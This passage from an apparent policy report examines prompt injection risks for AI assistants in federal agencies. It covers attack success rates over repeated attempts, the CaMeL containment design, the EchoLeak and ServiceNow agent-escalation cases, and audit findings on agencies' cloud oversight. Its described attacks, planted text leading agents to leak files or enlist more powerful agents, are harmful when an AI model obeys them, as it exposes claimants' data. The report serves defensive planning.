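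One kind of safeguard inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The other, which Anthropic used only in the browser test, blocks dangerous tool calls before they take effect. Both come with certain Anthropic products, so an agency that calls the model from its own program should find out whether it gets them. The agency can set up the same two checks with other filters, but it can't assume that Anthropic's scores will apply.

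Much of the weakness in coding came from Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, which guards against a different danger from injection. The filter sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the stronger Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the filter diverts the requests that look most like cyberattacks and may have left it the easier ones.

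An agency could therefore name Fable 5.1 in its security plan, test it carefully and still have an older model read the hostile document. Anthropic says it is working on how these filters interact. The agency cannot fix this itself, but it could ask its provider which model answers redirected requests and include such requests in its tests.

The risk also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Fable 5.1 has the opposite pattern, with coding much more vulnerable than screen operation. An agency should look for the score on the kind of work its assistant will do, and shouldn't expect the pattern to hold for the next model.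 Anthropic has already released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Low success rates and repeated attempts

If each hostile message has a 1% chance of misleading the assistant and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 500 messages has about a 99.3% chance of at least one success. The chance that all 500 fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

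| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A filter that catches half the attacks would reduce the 1% rate to 0.5%, but an attacker who sent 500 messages would still have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the total risk to 1%, the agency would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about one in 50,000 per message. Email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker who wants a particular file could plausibly send 500 messages.

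Real attempts aren't fully independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The most likely reason for the gap is that some tasks are easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts add less once attackers have succeeded on the easy ones.

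An average success rate of 1% can therefore describe different situations. Every message might have a 1% chance of working, in which case an attacker who keeps resending one is likely to succeed eventually. Or one message in a hundred might work every time, while the other 99 never do. In the second case, sending a message that doesn't work 500 times achieves nothing, but anyone who finds the one that works can use it on every office with the same assistant. An agency can tell the two cases apart if its testers record repeats of the same message separately from reworded ones.

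The agency has some control over how many times an attacker can attempt an injection. It can limit how many messages from one sender the assistant will process, alert staff when a filter blocks something, and have staff take over the mailbox after several suspicious emails. The model's provider usually can't do this for an agency's own program, since it sees only the prompts. An attacker could use many addresses, but that would take more work and might attract more attention.

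### Designs that restrict a misled model

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked mostly try to keep the model from being misled or to detect when it has been. CaMeL, a design from 2025, instead limits what planted text can cause the assistant to do. It works in several steps:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, listing which tools to use and in what order.
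2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a name or a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against fixed rules and refuses the call if a rule forbids it.

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to reply to an email about a claim. The assistant might plan to find the sender's claim, draft an answer and send it to the address on file. Instructions in the email could corrupt the draft or supply a false claim number, but they couldn't add a search for someone else's file, because the assistant wrote its plan before reading the email. The rule that a file's details go only to its recorded address would stop a false claim number from causing a leak.

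A customer can build CaMeL around a hosted model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines how businesses could use the design, explains that CaMeL treats the model as a black box and adds its controls outside it. The provider doesn't have to retrain the model or reveal how it works. But the customer must control the software that runs the tools, so an agency couldn't add CaMeL to a finished product like Copilot unless the seller allowed it.

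CaMeL is also more precise than a sandbox, an environment that restricts which systems a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandbox allows email, a misled model can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and refuse another depending on where the contents came from.

With the extra security, the assistant completes fewer tasks. A caseworker might ask it to "do whatever this email asks", which is reasonable when the email comes from a colleague. The assistant can't plan its steps without reading the email, and if it takes them from the email, it gives up the protection. The office could have the assistant stop and show the caseworker a proposed plan, but the caseworker would then have to do some of the work.

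Someone also has to write rules that let a caseworker send a file to a claimant's lawyer but don't let an attacker pose as the lawyer. *AgentGuardian* (2026) has software learn access rules for an agent. That could save a lot of work, but an official would still need to review the rules. If the software learns from normal use, its rules might allow emailing files to outside addresses, since caseworkers do so every day.

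The software that enforces the rules can also have flaws. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that several features of Python make it hard to prove in advance that information can't escape, and suggests that a stricter language would give better guarantees.

Like other limits on tools, CaMeL doesn't stop a planted sentence from distorting a summary, because the summary would still go to the right officer by a permitted route. The agency depends on careful readers to catch the distortion or a more resistant model to avoid it.

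### Two disclosed flaws and their remedies

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross describes it as an indirect injection that could take data out of an organization without any action by the user. Microsoft had written the software that retrieved the hostile text and handled Copilot's answers, so only Microsoft could fix the flaw at its source. It did so on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install.

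Customers could only have limited the damage beforehand, through their employees' file permissions.

ServiceNow's Now Assist uses AI agents to automate office work. In 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that planted text could lead one of these agents to enlist another with greater powers. ServiceNow regarded the agents' ability to call on one another as intended behaviour. The fix was for customers to change their configuration, for example by requiring a person to supervise powerful agents and by separating agents that did not need to work together.

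It is fair to expect customers to make such changes, because they know which agents need to cooperate, but ServiceNow chose the default settings. A provider can ship a product with agents separated and let customers connect them, which protects even customers who never read the documentation. When the fix is a settings change, each customer stays exposed until someone there learns of it and acts, whereas Microsoft's repair protected every customer on the repaired service.

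It is unclear whether either flaw affected these companies' government versions. Those versions can differ from the commercial ones, so an agency that learns of a flaw in a commercial assistant should ask whether its own version has the same feature and when, if at all, the provider fixed the flaw there, even if the provider has already fixed the commercial version.

### What each side can supply

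An agency's ability to contain prompt injection depends mostly on who wrote the software around the model. The table compares an assistant the agency builds on a hosted model with a finished product it buys.

| Part of the defence | The agency's own assistant | A finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Provider | Provider |
| Screening retrieved text | Agency, usually with a filter it buys | Provider, though the agency may have to switch it on |
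| Fixed rules on tool calls | Agency | Provider builds them, and the agency sets whatever the product lets it set |
| Limits on which records the assistant can reach | Agency | Agency, through its employees' permissions and the connectors it allows |
| Limiting repeated attempts | Agency | Both, since the provider may see attacks across many customers |
| Repairing a flaw in the tools or connectors | Agency for those it wrote, provider for the rest | Provider |
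| Changing unsafe settings | Agency | Agency, but the provider chooses the defaults |
| Measuring the model's resistance | Both | Both, if the provider permits the agency's tests |

If the benefits office built its own assistant, it would not need the provider's help to write the rules that would have protected the former spouse's file. If it bought a finished product, it might be unable to add those rules. It could still disconnect the mailbox, narrow the caseworkers' access or, if the product has a setting for it, stop the assistant from sending email. If these changes removed the reason for buying the assistant, the office would need the provider to build better limits or would have to do the work without the assistant.

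## Whether agencies and assessors do the work assigned to them

An agency that limits its assistant's tools has to keep those limits in place, which means reviewing permissions, saving the logs, reading the provider's notices and repeating the tests after a change. Auditors have been checking for more than a decade whether federal agencies do this sort of work for their cloud services.

None of these audits was designed to test an AI assistant, so they offer only indirect evidence about prompt injection defences. An agency that neglects permissions and logs on an ordinary cloud system may well neglect them on its AI assistant too. But an agency could do well in all of these audits without ever having tested how its assistant responds to an email containing planted instructions.

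### Inspectors general's findings, 2014 to 2024

For examples of agencies failing in their cloud duties, FedRAMP refers readers to *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security*. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which brings together agencies' internal watchdogs, published it in March 2026. It draws on 35 reports issued between April 2014 and February 2024 by 19 inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

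| Subject | Reports with findings | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and monitoring data | 15 | In 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no inventory of its data in the cloud |
| Assessing and authorizing systems | 13 | In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not implemented FedRAMP controls that were its job as the customer |
| Overseeing providers | 12 | In 2019, the National Institutes of Health did not adequately check whether a provider was protecting sensitive data |
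| Managing identities and access | 12 | In 2015, 82% of the accounts in a Postal Service audit had gone unused for 90 days but still had access |
| Managing configurations | 11 | In 2019, assessments at the Census Bureau recorded security settings as in place when they were not |
| Continuous monitoring | 10 | In 2022, the Internal Revenue Service was not carrying out required security reviews of a cloud platform |

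Some reports appear under several subjects. The counts aren't failure rates, because auditors choose where to look and the council's team used only the 35 of its initial 42 reports that had findings in common. The team also didn't check whether agencies had since fixed the problems, so the older cases are mostly evidence about the past.

The SEC's mistake resembles marking a hybrid control as fully inherited. CIGIE warns that agencies can misunderstand shared responsibility and assume the provider fully protects their applications and data. The Census Bureau had assessments on file, but they were wrong.

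Five inspectors general also found that their agencies had no complete list of the cloud systems they used. NASA, for instance, had 20 unapproved cloud services in 2017. An agency can't test an assistant it doesn't know about, and a tool like Agent Designer lets staff create one in minutes.

Auditors may not look for injection either. A companion guide for them, CIGIE's *Office of Inspector General Best Practices for Cloud Computing* (2026), recommends nine practices, such as checking that users have no more access than they need and that the agency reviews its audit logs, but none is specifically about AI. An auditor who followed the guide might discover that the benefits office's assistant can open every claimant's file, but would have no particular reason to test whether an email can make the assistant send out a file.

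### Officials who relied on earlier approvals

In its February 2023 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) examined five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps systems. It checked whether authorizing officials had considered the cloud provider's known risks before signing each ATO and periodically afterwards. All five systems ran on cloud services with the right FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals, but none of the officials had reviewed all the required documents, which include the assessor's annual report, the list of unfixed weaknesses and the monthly monitoring reports.

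| System | The official's explanation |
|---|---|
| Army explosives safety system | Did not know of the requirement, and thought the earlier approvals had already considered those risks |
| Navy Enterprise Resource Planning | Relied on internal scans and the earlier approvals |
| Air Force Tailored Multitenancy Integrated Service | Reviewed the risks before the first ATO but had no evidence of it, and did not review later monitoring documents |
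| Air Force Cloud One | Relied on internal scans after granting the ATO |
| Marine Corps MarineNet | Did not request the documents |

All five officials believed that the FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals had dealt with the risk. Yet the auditors found significant vulnerabilities that the providers hadn't fixed, including some that could let an attacker bypass user authentication or gain greater privileges. The officials could have learned about open vulnerabilities from documents they were supposed to read.

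The auditors' sample of five systems was small and not statistical, but they suspected that the problem was systemic. An official who never opens the provider's documents won't find out whether they record any prompt injection tests.

The Army and Navy agreed to re-evaluate their authorizations to operate. The public listing for the DoD OIG (2023) audit shows one recommendation still open, that the Air Force do the same for its two systems.

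### GAO's audits

Agencies sometimes haven't written down who is responsible for what. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2023) examined six practices at the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury, and found that none of the four had fully implemented all six. SecurityWeek's Ionut Arghire reported that the Treasury still had to define security responsibilities for some of its finished software services.

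GAO (2023) found that Agriculture had documented security responsibilities for all three of its systems but had not fully implemented continuous monitoring for any of them. GAO made 35 recommendations to the four agencies, and nine remained unfinished in April 2026.

For *Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO examined one platform and one finished software service at each of four agencies between April 2025 and June 2026: the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration (SBA). The last column of the table is an interpretation, since GAO's criteria didn't cover prompt injection.

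| Practice | Fully implemented | An example of what was missing | Possible effect in an injection attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 3 of 8 systems | Veterans Affairs had no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs | Staff could not trace a leaked file to the email that caused the leak |
| Incident response | 3 of 8 systems | State had no procedures for coordinating with its platform's provider | Staff might not know whom to call about the model |
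| Service level agreements | 5 of 8 systems | Veterans Affairs' agreement for its software had no enforcement mechanisms | The agency would have little hold over a provider that broke its promises |

Transportation met all the criteria for both of its systems, and State met them all for its software service. State and the SBA had more monitoring gaps on their platforms than on their finished software. Agencies build their own AI assistants on platforms, so this could be a bad sign for those assistants, but the sample is small and the difference may be due to chance.

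GAO rated agencies on the evidence they supplied, so a low rating can reflect poor records. GAO withdrew a finding against the Transportation Department after it sent additional documents. Other agencies had the same chance. SBA officials promised a signed security plan for their platform but didn't send one. Veterans Affairs said a vendor had tested incident response in October 2025, but it couldn't show GAO the results.

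Veterans Affairs agreed with its five recommendations and planned to act on them by November 2026. State neither agreed nor disagreed but described new procedures, and the SBA didn't comment.

Contracts have improved slowly too. GAO found in September 2024 that 17 of 24 large agencies had no guidance requiring remediation plans for providers that failed to comply. By April 2026, agencies had fully implemented only five of GAO's 17 recommendations. Weak contract guidance would make a provider's prompt injection test results harder to get.

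### FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High

An official who reads the provider's documents may still find too little in them. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), an article from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reports on GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. In late 2024, government reviewers complained that a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" left them unable to assess the cloud's overall security with confidence. They said Microsoft had tried and failed for years to fully explain how it protects data moving between servers.

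FedRAMP approved the product anyway. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's report that the approval included a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies. The notice protects an agency only if an official reads it and has the time and expertise to investigate further.

According to a ProPublica story reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Federal cyber experts called Microsoft’s cloud a “pile of shit”* (2026), the Justice Department discovered one of the gaps in 2025, when it learned from earlier ProPublica reporting that China-based engineers were servicing its sensitive cloud systems. Microsoft used the same arrangement in GCC High. A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged that the written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, but said the company had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based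 engineers on government systems.

GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that cases go to investigators when there is credible evidence that a provider made materially false statements. That deals with dishonest providers but doesn't help a reviewer who receives a package that is merely incomplete.

Senior Pentagon officials said they hadn't known about the foreign engineers or the "digital escorts" who supervised them (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation*). The department now allows only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems, and requires escorts to understand the technology they supervise.

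ProPublica's findings on GCC High weaken the assumption that an approved package gives an agency all the important information about a service. If reviewers could approve a product without a full account of how its data moved, they could also approve an AI assistant without knowing which hostile documents anyone had tested it on. Poor documentation doesn't prove that a service is insecure, though, and the findings don't show how well Microsoft defends Copilot against prompt injection.

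### Who pays the assessor

Providers hire and pay the independent assessors who examine their services, which Dudley and Burke describe as a potential conflict of interest. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with the assessment firm Kratos told ProPublica that Microsoft's role in the process was like "leading the witness". Kratos replied that it determines whether a provider has documented its controls accurately, but didn't say whether Microsoft had done so in the security plan it gave the Defense Department.

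According to Gadget Review, which summarized ProPublica's findings, Kratos and another assessor, Coalfire, privately told FedRAMP they hadn't received all the security information they needed. Kratos still maintained that GCC High met the requirements. If this account is right, agencies that read only the formal assessment would have missed the assessors' important reservation.

An assessment firm that hopes for repeat business from the cloud provider paying it has little reason to insist on a prompt injection test that FedRAMP's rules don't require. Payment alone doesn't discredit an assessment, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books.

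Assessors also depend on what the provider shows them. The Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with misrepresenting a cloud platform's security. Prosecutors allege she hid deficiencies from the company's assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

FedRAMP's 20x process should make a misleading one-off demonstration less useful, because providers at the higher classes must supply six months of automated results. But those results don't have to cover prompt injection.

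### What continuous monitoring demands of agency staff

Under 20x, providers continuously produce security data that software can read. An agency's software can compare each set of figures with the last and alert staff to changes, so staff don't have to search for them in a long document. This could have helped the five Defense Department officials, although somebody would still have had to set up the alerts and respond to them.

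FedRAMP expects agencies to do several things during ongoing authorization:

- Review the provider's reports and decide whether any change affects the risk the official accepted in the ATO.
- Review vulnerability information as often as the system's risk requires, using automation where possible.
- Follow changes to the provider's configuration guide and keep the agency's own settings consistent with the ATO.
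- Manage the agency's accounts, review its logs and keep a list of the weaknesses it is responsible for.
- Tell the provider and FedRAMP when new information seriously concerns the authorizing official.

If a certified service inherits controls from another provider's package, the agency must also monitor that package where it affects the agency's use. An agency that bought an assistant running on another company's cloud might therefore have to follow two sets of reports.

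When GAO chose agencies for its 2026 audit, it calculated that the median agency used 56 FedRAMP services. Providers must report on vulnerabilities at least monthly, so an agency with 56 services would receive at least 672 such reports a year. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews and therefore rely on providers' claims and the assessors those providers pay.

FedRAMP can't easily make up for the shortage. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes it as tiny and an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. FedRAMP also doesn't see monitoring on agencies' behalf as its job. Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the White House's 2024 memorandum on the programme, criticized this attitude, telling ProPublica that the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes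 wrong.

Automation can do much of the reading, but staff still need the time and skill to repeat their injection tests when they get an alert that the provider has changed its model.

Agencies also have to receive the alert, so FedRAMP asks them to keep contact addresses that still work when people change jobs. When GAO asked the State Department for evidence that it had reviewed its platform provider's reports, the department didn't supply the evidence and noted that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization.
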